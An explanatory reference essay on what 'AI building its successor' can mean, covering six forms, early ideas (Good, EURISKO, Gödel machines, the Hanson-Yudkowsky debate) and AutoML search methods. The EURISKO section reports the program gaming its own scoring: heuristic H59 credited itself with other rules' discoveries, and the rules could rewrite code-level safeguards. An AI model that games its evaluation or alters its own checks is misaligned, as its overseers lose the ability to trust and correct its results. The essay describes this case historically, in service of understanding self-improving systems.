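# What it could mean for AI to build its successor, from hyperparameter search to replacing the world's AI researchers

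## What "AI built its successor" could mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. Announcements and headlines tend to reduce it to a sentence like "this model was built by its predecessor", which can be true of very different events. It could mean that an engineer listed twenty settings, last year's model started a short training run with each, and the company trained its new product with the setting that scored best. The predecessor built the new model only in a loose sense, since any simple tuning program could have done the same job. The sentence could also mean that every AI researcher in the world had stopped working, and last year's model designed the new one, ran the experiments and carried out the training.

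Real announcements are similarly open to interpretation. In February 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming work, as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team used early versions to debug the training run, manage the release and diagnose test results. One researcher had the model write simple text classifiers to estimate how often it asked trial users to clarify their requests. Futurism, a tech news site, took this to mean in *Creation Myth* that the model had helped human coders with some of their tasks, which is a fair reading of OpenAI's list.

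Specialists use the term just as loosely. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use "RSI" for any case where a model's abilities help produce better models, while others reserve it for development that involves no people. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what work goes into building a model.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them whenever the model makes mistakes. Developers arrange the training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides their work into stages.

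Developers first collect text, code, images and other data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and decide how much of each kind to include. They also choose an architecture, the plan of the network's layers and connections. Most leading models use the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most to each other. Before training, developers also set the hyperparameters, which training itself does not adjust. One is the learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each correction. Mistakes in these choices can last, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* recounts one that the field corrected only in 2022, a faulty rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger transformer and more training data.

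Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous number of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers track the model's "loss", which measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

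Engineers build a scaffold, also called a harness, around the finished model. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn the model into an agent. An agent works in a loop, where it can run code, read the result and try again, instead of answering once and stopping. Every stage also needs an evaluator to score the work. The evaluator may be a test suite, a benchmark, another model or a person.

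Developers base each of these choices on experiments. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so they cannot try every idea at full size. Instead, they train smaller models with and without a change, compare the scores, and hope that the gain carries over to the large run. They are largely looking for algorithmic progress, which means better methods that achieve the same capability with less computation. The research group Epoch AI measures this progress by how much more computation an older method would need to reach the same loss, so a new method that needs half the computation is a 2x gain. Three well-known improvements to the transformer (a way of normalising signals between layers, a way of encoding word order and a faster attention routine) together gave about 3.5x in Epoch AI's small-scale test. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario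 Amodei, as putting the typical small discovery at about 1.2x and the rare very large one at about 10x.

Such gains multiply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team, attributes this kind of progress largely to the accumulation of many small changes, and less to breakthroughs like the transformer. An AI that can only find 1.2x improvements could therefore still do much of the work of improving AI.

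### Who does the work, and what it runs on

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of building AI into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Both kinds of work range from narrow to open-ended. A new employee might be asked to fix a broken button. A more experienced one is asked to investigate a slow network and has to work out how, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. An AI system may be excellent at the first kind of assignment and poor at the last, so "AI does the engineering" is ambiguous unless it specifies how open-ended the work is.

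Labour is also only half of what research consumes. Researchers have ideas and write the code to test them, and computing power runs the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, illustrates the relation with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

The exponents are one modeller's assumption. Under them, if AI multiplied a company's research labour by ten and computing for experiments stayed the same, progress would speed up by 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times. Replacing people with AI also increases the need for computing, because the AI researchers need chips in addition to those used for experiments and the final training run. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a purely digital researcher working at superhuman speed has to wait for experiments to finish.

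### Six forms

"AI built its successor" can refer to at least six things. They appear here roughly from the least to the most demanding.

1. Search within a fixed space. A program tries settings, architectures or data mixtures from a set of options that people wrote down. For example, it trains a hundred small networks with different learning rates and keeps the best.
2. Model-written program search. A language model writes candidate code, including code for agents like itself, and a fixed test picks the winners. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices in this manner.
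3. Research execution. AI agents carry out research tasks whose goals people set. Anthropic, for instance, gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety and left them to design and run the experiments.
4. Unattended successor training. AI runs every step from an existing model to a better one by known methods, with no person involved. Imagine that a company's staff go on holiday for three months and come back to a stronger model, made by the usual recipe.
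5. Lab-level research. AI replaces a leading company's researchers, including their choice of problems and their new ideas. In this case the staff never come back, and the company's research keeps its pace.
6. Community-level research. AI matches the combined creative research output of all AI researchers worldwide. The methods that universities, companies and independent researchers would have invented over the coming years, perhaps including the next transformer, come from machines.

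The last two are different, though easy to confuse. A company also uses ideas from outside, and Anthropic says paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. A lab could therefore do well for some time without producing one, and so could an AI that replaced its staff. An AI that replaced the whole field would have no one else to supply them.

### Four questions that tell them apart

A reader can better understand a claim about AI building AI by asking what the AI does, who sets the goal and judges the result, whose output is the standard for comparison, and whether the product improves the process that made it.

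On the first point, the share of work AI does can be misleading, because any remaining human work limits the speedup. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already met a version of it, as human review became a bottleneck when AI wrote more of the code. In forms four to six, unlike the earlier ones, people do none of the work that the form covers.

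The second question is who controls the target. In Anthropic's safety experiment, the agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Scoring well on a fixed test is a lesser achievement than judging well what to test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and concludes that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator while people audit the outcome. Very few let a system change its own definition of "better", which would leave people with the least influence over the direction.

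Authors use similar terms for quite different milestones. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several examples. One author's milestone is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does. Another author requires an AI that can replace every researcher at such a company, and a third includes all the human work needed to speed up science. A definition should also take cost into account. A system that equaled a good researcher but cost a thousand times the salary would be a scientific landmark, but it would barely change how fast a company works.

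The fourth question separates automation from recursion. A tuning program that produces a better classifier of bird photographs has improved an AI model, but the process stops there because the classifier cannot tune anything. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, searched for good moves and trained its network on the results, and the better network then made the next search stronger. This was a true loop within chess or Go, but AlphaZero never got better at designing game-playing programs, because people had fixed its design. A coding model that speeds up the training of the next coding model creates a wider loop. The strength of such a loop, and whether it can speed itself up, depend among other things on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues stress that even full automation of AI research need not lead to acceleration.

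On these questions, the GPT-5.3-Codex announcement seems to describe partial research execution. The model did debugging, analysis and operational work, while people set the goals and judged the results. The only measure given was the team's impression that its own work had gone much faster. Early versions of the model helped improve later ones, so there was some feedback.

The six forms are a way of ordering the cases made for this reference, not a standard scale, and real systems can fit more than one. For example, Anthropic routinely tests Claude by having it make a piece of training code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The fixed checks make this resemble program search, but Claude also plans its own experiments, as a research agent would. Some practices fit none of the six forms. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of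 a stronger "teacher" model, so an earlier model supplies the training data, but people may do all the rest.

Reaching one form also doesn't mean that the next is close. Unattended training needs reliability over weeks and a recipe that already works, while lab-level research needs judgement about which problems matter. Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's training methods can produce that judgement, but allows that "research taste" may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. The forms could arrive out of order, since an AI system might contribute a valuable new idea, a piece of lab-level research, before any system can be trusted alone with a three-month training run.

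A forecaster has to know which form is meant because each has its own criterion for success and its own evidence. Two people who predict "AI that builds its successor" by the same year may disagree about nearly everything if one means a known recipe running unattended and the other means a replacement for the world's researchers, and people whose dates are decades apart may hold the same view of the technology. A record score on a fixed optimisation task provides a lot of evidence about program search but rather little about choosing research problems. The consequences also differ, since a company that saves its engineers some debugging and one that no longer needs researchers pose different problems for everyone else. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but this demand has a definite meaning only once someone has specified which work, done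 by which system, would violate it.

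## The idea before any working system, 1965–2008

The idea that machines might design better machines is older than any program that could try it. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this remark in a timeline of early arguments. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a more specific mechanism in 1959 and gave the best-known version of it in 1965.

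### A machine that out-designs its designers

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion", which runs as follows:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
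2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any human designer.
3. People managed to design this machine, so a better designer should manage a better one.
4. The better machine can repeat the step, and so can its successors, until they leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

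The second step follows from the definition. The third is plausible but not certain, since the first machine might already be close to the best that could be designed. The fourth also requires that the improvements not shrink or slow down too quickly, an assumption Good left unstated.

Good's argument depends mostly on its first step. A program that tries a hundred learning rates and keeps the best one falls far short of his definition, so its success is not evidence for his conclusion. Good also didn't think the computers of the 1960s were close to meeting the definition. In a passage quoted on the website organism.earth, he said that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, but that people had more imagination.

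The definition is also broader than the argument requires, because the four steps would work with a machine that surpassed people only at designing AI. In another respect the definition is less demanding than some later ones, because it compares the machine with any single person and not with a whole profession working together. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He did not predict how machines would design the later ones, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

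### Rules that change rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO, a program that had no general intelligence but could alter its own rules. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try a more general version of it". AM found many known concepts but could not find powerful new heuristics for the new fields it reached. EURISKO treated heuristics as another subject to explore. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a system that stores every rule in the same format as the concepts it works on, so that one rule can rewrite another.

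In one case, a heuristic labelled H12 had succeeded many times, so EURISKO followed another heuristic and tried to generalise it. The program replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or", which made the new version seem relevant far more often without making it any more useful. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It then tracked how they performed, and one that survived was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

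EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rulebook by hand, along with a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program changed the fleet, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which guided the next changes. The resulting fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won again in 1982. Some of what the program had learned carried over, including a heuristic that the right choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it.

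This was a real feedback loop, but a person was part of it. The program ran for about 1,300 hours of computing time, and each morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. Most of the discoveries were loopholes in the game. For example, under the rules, a hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people aboard, which was still enough to run the ship.

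EURISKO gained less in elementary mathematics, where it produced some useful general heuristics but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that great minds had already found most of what shallow exploration could uncover there, or that the program stored its mathematical knowledge too rigidly. Attempts to let EURISKO modify its own control code, which determined what it did next, always produced bugs.

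Lenat traced much of the difficulty to how the program represented its rules. AM's concepts had been short pieces of LISP code, and LISP suits mathematics so well that a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics were much longer, some with conditions or actions that filled more than a page, and small changes to them almost always produced nonsense. Over six years Lenat's group broke the heuristics into small labelled parts, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful variants began to appear. EURISKO could eventually propose new kinds of parts itself, but people had done most of the redesign that made its self-modification work.

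EURISKO also corrupted its own scoring. Lenat found that a heuristic called H59 had risen almost to the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. The program's rules could also modify any safeguard written in ordinary code, so the group finally protected the scoring with a small core of code that the rules could not change.

Lenat's paper ends hopefully, with plans to concentrate on designing three-dimensional circuits. Four years later, in *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) looked back on the excitement over AM and observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a long project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand.

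### Proof before every change

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system that could rewrite its own software without a person to sort the changes. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world, and the other looks for rewrites of any part of the machine's software, including itself. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving mathematically that it is worthwhile.

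"Worthwhile" has an exact meaning here. The designers specify a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment *t* to the end of the machine's life *T*:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

They also supply axioms, statements that the machine takes as given, which describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and what they know of its environment. From these the machine must prove that

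u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

The right-hand side includes the chance that further searching would find something better. A proof therefore shows that making this change now is better than continuing to search, so the machine cannot get stuck by accepting the first small gain it finds. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, but it is optimal only relative to the axioms and the initial search program. The requirement also addresses the problem of H59, because the machine may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the replacement is better by the standard of the old one.

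Schmidhuber demanded proof instead of trial and error because, if the goal is to do well over the machine's whole lifetime, fully testing one way of behaving may take that whole lifetime. A proof could settle the question much sooner. Some such proofs are easy to imagine. For example, doubling the speed of a routine that the machine will use for years is clearly worth the moment it takes to install the change.

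Most useful changes are much harder to prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much about such cases either. That is fair if people also insist on proof, but engineers routinely adopt changes because they worked in repeated trials.

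Time is the more practical obstacle. The initial searcher tests small proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the computing time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has ten instructions and the program that would find the needed proof is twenty instructions long, its share is one part in 10^20, and the search could take roughly 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber treats this factor as a constant and leaves it out when he guarantees that the search is efficient. The machine could in principle install a faster searcher, but it would have to find the first proof with the slow one. His paper leaves open which theorems designers should supply in advance to make the machine practical.

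Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, was still working on an implementation ten years later. In the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he considered self-inspection solved, since his system could pause to inspect its own running code at about 50 million points per second. The proofs remained difficult because the prover had limited resources and was itself part of the program it reasoned about, which changed while it worked. Steunebrink also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true, which is a difficulty for a machine that has to show that the future proofs of its rewritten self will be correct.

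A Gödel machine's axioms may also describe its environment incorrectly. Steunebrink told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, that designers cannot describe a real environment in all its complexity or foresee where a machine will end up. A valid proof from wrong axioms could therefore approve a harmful change. Systems from the 2020s that borrow the Gödel machine's name use tests instead of proofs.

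### Improving the product and improving the improver

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated self-improving AI with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.

Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" in a strict sense, for an AI that rewrites the algorithm it thinks with. He distinguished the designer from the things it designs. Human progress has some feedback, because writing, science and computers help people make further discoveries, but the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An engineer who uses a computer to design a faster one gains a better tool, but the engineer's mind works as before. An AI could improve the algorithm that gives it its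 design skill, and the improved version could do so again.

On this definition, a large effect is not enough. Yudkowsky thought that a generation of children born with an average IQ of 140 might change society in almost inconceivable ways. He still would not call it an intelligence explosion, because the gains from each round would come slowly even before counting the eighteen years it takes a child to grow up. He accepted that the Gödel machine qualified in principle as a genuine case of recursion. EURISKO partly qualified, but he thought it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people search a huge space of possibilities efficiently. People still dispute whether a company's AI meets the strict definition if it helps to train a separate, better model.

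A process can be applied to itself without being recursive in this strong sense. A compiler translates programs into a form the computer can run, and a good one also makes them faster. If it compiles its own code, it runs faster, but its translations are no better, so a second pass gains nothing. Yudkowsky expected most self-improving systems either to stop like this or to take off. According to a summary from the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he thought progress at an ordinary human pace extremely unlikely.

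Hanson doubted that one system could get far ahead of everyone else. He thought most innovation consists of many modest improvements by many people, who copy, sell and combine them. He asked readers whether they would invest in an imaginary company, UberTool, that promised to outgrow the rest of the economy by making tools that helped it make better tools. His closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory built computer tools partly to speed up its own work. Engelbart's ideas spread through the industry, but his laboratory did not take it over.

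Sharing reduces the advantage a company gains from using AI in its own research. If a company produces 5% of the useful ideas in its field and can copy the other 95%, an AI that doubles the company's own output increases its total supply of ideas by only 5%. If nobody shared anything, the same AI would double that supply. Hanson's reply thus introduced the whole research community as the standard of comparison. An AI that equalled one laboratory's staff would be one contributor among many, and it would have to outdo the others' combined work to pull ahead of them.

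Yudkowsky answered that AIs built on different principles might find it hard to exchange what they had learned, and that a decisive insight could stay inside one project. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to entirely new abilities. He and Hanson also interpreted EURISKO differently. Lenat had explained his turn to Cyc by saying that EURISKO lacked a large store of knowledge, and Hanson found this quite plausible. If Lenat was right, progress would depend more on accumulating a lot of knowledge, which many people can supply, than on one brilliant change of design.

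### How hard the next step is

Neither side could settle the matter without knowing how the difficulty of improvement changes as the machines get better. If each machine is 10% better than the one before, twenty improvements produce a machine nearly seven times as good as the original. If the first gain is 10% and each later one is half the size of the last, no machine is ever more than about 1.2 times as good as the original, however many follow. Steady gains of 10% would not produce an explosion either if each took twice as long to find as the last, because the twentieth would take about 500,000 times as long as the first.

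Good's argument is compatible with all three cases. Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees that a change is worth making but doesn't estimate how large it will be or how long it will take to find another. Yudkowsky reasoned largely from evolution and Hanson from economic history, and neither had measurements of AI improving AI. Lenat came closest to providing some. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO found 11 heuristics that he considered valuable, but he gave only the total, so we can't tell whether the last ones were harder to find than the first.

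## Automated search over settings, architectures and data, 2012–2023

In the 2010s, programs much less ambitious than EURISKO began to produce the kind of measurements that Yudkowsky and Hanson had lacked. These programs belong to the first of the six forms, search within a fixed space, and they searched over settings, network designs and ways of preparing data. They scored each candidate on examples kept out of training. Researchers call the field AutoML, short for automated machine learning.

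The choices were worth automating because they strongly affected results. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, an early paper in the field, notes that several recent advances in image classification had come from better configurations of existing techniques rather than new approaches to learning. People had traditionally picked configurations by hand, which works well when they can run only a few trials, but large computer clusters made many more trials possible.

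### Choosing the settings

The simplest automatic method is grid search. A developer lists a few values for each hyperparameter, and a program trains a model with every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. Four values for each of seven hyperparameters require 4^7, or 16,384, training runs.

Random search draws each value at random from a permitted range. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) showed in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that it usually works better than a grid when only a few of the settings matter. Suppose a developer can do nine training runs and has to set the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples the network processes between corrections. Suppose also that only the learning rate affects the result, and that good values cover a tenth of its range. A three-by-three grid tries three learning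 rates, each with three batch sizes, so it has about a one in three chance of including a good one. Nine random trials test nine different learning rates, and the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%. A developer who knew that batch size was irrelevant could do better still with nine evenly spaced learning rates, but the settings that matter vary from task to task.

Bergstra and Bengio tested this on eight image datasets, using a small neural network with seven hyperparameters. Eight random trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials. On any one dataset, only one to four of the seven hyperparameters had much effect. The learning rate always mattered, but which others mattered varied by dataset. When the search also included ways of preprocessing the images, random search needed 32 trials to beat grid search consistently, because many of these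 options hurt performance. With 64 or more trials, however, it found better models than it had without the preprocessing options.

Random search ignores the results of earlier trials. Bayesian optimisation uses them to build a statistical model that predicts the error of every untested configuration and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, chose the next trial by its expected improvement over the best result so far:

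expected improvement = σ × [γ × Φ(γ) + φ(γ)], where γ = (best error so far − μ) / σ

Here μ is the predicted error, σ is the uncertainty, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If the best error so far is 20%, a configuration with a predicted error of 19.5% and an uncertainty of 0.2 points has an expected improvement of 0.50 points. A second configuration, with a predicted error of 21% and an uncertainty of 3 points, has an expected improvement of 0.76 points. The program tries the second one because it could turn out much better than predicted, and a failure wastes only one trial.

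Snoek and colleagues used the method to tune nine hyperparameters of a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. A human expert had already tuned this network to an error of 18%, which matched the best published result. The program reached 14.98%, with a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than the expert's. That figure is open to doubt, because Li, Jamieson and colleagues (*Hyperband*, 2016) could not reproduce it even with the settings that Snoek's team sent them. Li's team reached 17.0% with their own search on the same architecture, which was still better than the expert's result.

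Hyperband saves computing by abandoning weak configurations early. It is built on successive halving, although the usual version keeps a third of the configurations after each round instead of half. For example, it might train 81 configurations for one pass through the data. The best 27 then get three passes, the best 9 get nine, the best 3 get 27, and the last one gets 81. Each of the five rounds takes 81 passes, so the total is 405, compared with 6,561 for training every configuration for the full 81 passes.

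A good configuration that starts slowly may drop out in the first round. Hyperband therefore repeats the procedure with fewer candidates and longer trials, ending with a version that trains five configurations in full. On three image datasets it was more than 20 times as fast as random search, and on two of them it was over ten times as fast as the standard Bayesian methods. On the third, a set of photographed house numbers, the Bayesian methods did about as well as Hyperband, and one that, like Hyperband, stopped weak candidates early did better.

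### Designing the network

Hyperparameter search usually adjusts a network whose overall plan is fixed. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to propose the plan of another, the child. Their search for an image classifier repeated four steps:

1. The controller writes a description of a child network, layer by layer. For each layer it chooses the height, width and number of the filters, which are small patterns that the layer slides across the image. The options come from short lists; the height, for instance, is 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels. The controller also chooses which earlier layers feed into this one.
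2. A program builds the child and trains it from scratch, with 50 passes through 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.
3. The program measures the child's accuracy on 5,000 other images. The cube of this accuracy is the controller's reward, R.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller's weights, making the choices behind a good child more likely and those behind a poor one less likely.

The adjustment in the last step follows this rule:

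change in the controller's weights ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log P(architecture)

The second factor is the direction that would make the controller more likely to propose the same architecture again. The baseline b is a running average of earlier results. A child that beats the average therefore pushes the controller towards similar designs, and one that falls short pushes it away, without anyone having to work out why a design worked.

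The search trained 12,800 architectures, 800 at a time, each on its own graphics processor (GPU). According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), it took two weeks and started the field's modern resurgence. The best network it found had 39 layers and an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, and the error fell to 3.65%. The best human-designed network of a similar kind had an error of 3.74%, and a version of that network with one more efficiency technique had 3.46%. With this manual change, the search had roughly equalled the best human designs.

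In a second experiment, Zoph and Le searched for a recurrent cell, the repeated unit in networks that process text one word at a time. The best cell had a perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. When they put the cell into Google's translation system without retuning anything, it raised the standard quality score by 0.5 points. The gain was small, but it shows that the cell was useful beyond the test it was selected on.

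Few laboratories could spare 800 GPUs for an architecture search. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* that the existing method trained each candidate network to completion just to measure its accuracy, then discarded the weights. Their method, ENAS, treats every candidate as a path through one large network. Candidates that use the same connection share its weights, so a new candidate's weights are already largely trained.

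ENAS needed one GPU for less than 16 hours. An improved version of Zoph and Le's method had used 450 GPUs for three to four days, or more than 32,000 GPU-hours. ENAS found a network with an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for the earlier method. Weights that suit one architecture may not suit another, so scores obtained with shared weights are only a rough guide to how well a candidate would do if trained alone.

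### Preparing the data

The controller method also works for choices about data. Developers of image classifiers often rotate, shift or distort their training pictures so that the network learns to recognise an object in many forms. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) searched for the best combination of these changes. Each candidate policy was a set of rules, each of which applied two operations with a certain probability and strength. The best policies raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, from the previous record of 83.1% to 83.5%, and cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% to 1.5%.

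*Population Based Augmentation* (2019) reports that the search method of Cubuk and colleagues required training thousands of models to completion to give the controller scores to learn from. But they found that an augmentation policy from one dataset also helped on others, so later users could benefit without repeating the search.

Developers of language models must also choose how much of their training text comes from web pages, books, encyclopedias and other sources. DoReMi, a 2023 method, trains a small model to find the proportions, giving more weight to the kinds of text on which that model has the most left to learn. The developers then train a much larger model on the same mixture. Using a small model reduces the compute the search needs, but people still decide how to divide the text into kinds.

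### How much the search itself contributed

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared sophisticated search methods with random search and made it less clear how much credit the sophisticated methods deserved. Earlier comparisons had tested few random architectures. Pham and colleagues had tested only one, and the paper on DARTS, a leading method that adjusts architectures gradually by gradient descent, had tested 24 on images. Li and Talwalkar stopped weak candidates early, which let them try more than 700 architectures with roughly the same amount of computing as their own DARTS run. They also tried random search with shared weights.

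| Search method | Best error on CIFAR-10 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published by Pham and colleagues | 2.89% | not given |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.62% | 2.78% |
| Random search with early stopping | 2.85% | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.71% | 2.85% |

DARTS did slightly better than random search with shared weights on images. On the Penn Treebank, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 published for DARTS. A second run with different random numbers gave a worse result, 56.5, so luck could decide which method looked best. Few papers let readers check for this. Of twelve that had introduced new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018, none supplied everything needed to reproduce its result exactly. Hand-designed networks also remained competitive, and one had the lowest perplexity in the Penn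 Treebank comparison, at 54.4.

Random choices can do this well only if good architectures are common among the options. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) argued in *AutoML-Zero* that they were common because people had built the search spaces from components that experts had already refined. A random arrangement of such components is often a good network. On this view, the people who designed the search spaces deserve much of the credit for the results.

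AutoML-Zero removed most of that help. It built algorithms from 65 mathematical operations, most of them taught by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Each candidate was a complete learning algorithm, with one part to set up the memory, one to make predictions, and one to learn from the correct answers. The evolutionary search started with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a random change, such as a new instruction or a different constant, and deleted the oldest program in the population. The tasks were very small, so the search could test thousands of algorithms a second on each processor core.

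Good algorithms were extremely rare in this space. On the easy task of fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. On harder tasks, random search found nothing, while evolution built a two-layer neural network and rediscovered backpropagation, the usual procedure for calculating how to change each weight.

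In a longer experiment, evolved algorithms learned to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. The best one was 84.06% accurate, against 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same total computing. It added noise to its inputs, rescaled the corrections to its weights to a standard size, and summed its weights over the course of training. These steps all resemble techniques that people already used. The search also adapted the algorithms to the length of training. A learning rate that shrank over time appeared in all 30 runs when training had to be short, compared with 3 of 30 when it was longer.

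These algorithms were still far behind the best of their time. The available instructions could not express convolution, the sliding of filters that image networks rely on, and they included no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. People also had to untangle the evolved code before they could tune it for new tasks. A search among expert-made parts could thus match the best networks, though it contributed rather little to their design. When a search had to produce most of the design itself, it rediscovered things that people already knew.

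### In what sense AI designed AI

The controller in Zoph and Le's experiment was a neural network that chose the layers of another neural network, so in a literal sense AI designed AI. But people supplied the lists of options, the data, the training procedure and the score, and they adjusted the winning network afterwards. The comparison was also modest, because it matched the winning network against particular published networks on a small benchmark, not the controller against the researchers who had invented convolution and the other ideas on the lists.

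Zoph and Le wrote that the controller, the network that proposed designs, "will learn to improve its search over time", and within a single search it did. But it learned only which options on one list scored well, while its own design and learning rule stayed the same. The better networks it found did not improve the next search.

The text experiment came closer to a loop. Its controller was made of LSTM cells, a widely used type of recurrent cell, and it found a cell that predicted text better than an LSTM. Someone could have rebuilt the controller with the new cell and run the search again. Zoph and Le do not report trying this, and it would probably have gained little. Training the child networks took nearly all the computing, so a better controller could help only by reducing the number of child networks needed. Li and Talwalkar's results suggest that even random choices came close to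 the best available, which would leave a better controller little room for improvement.

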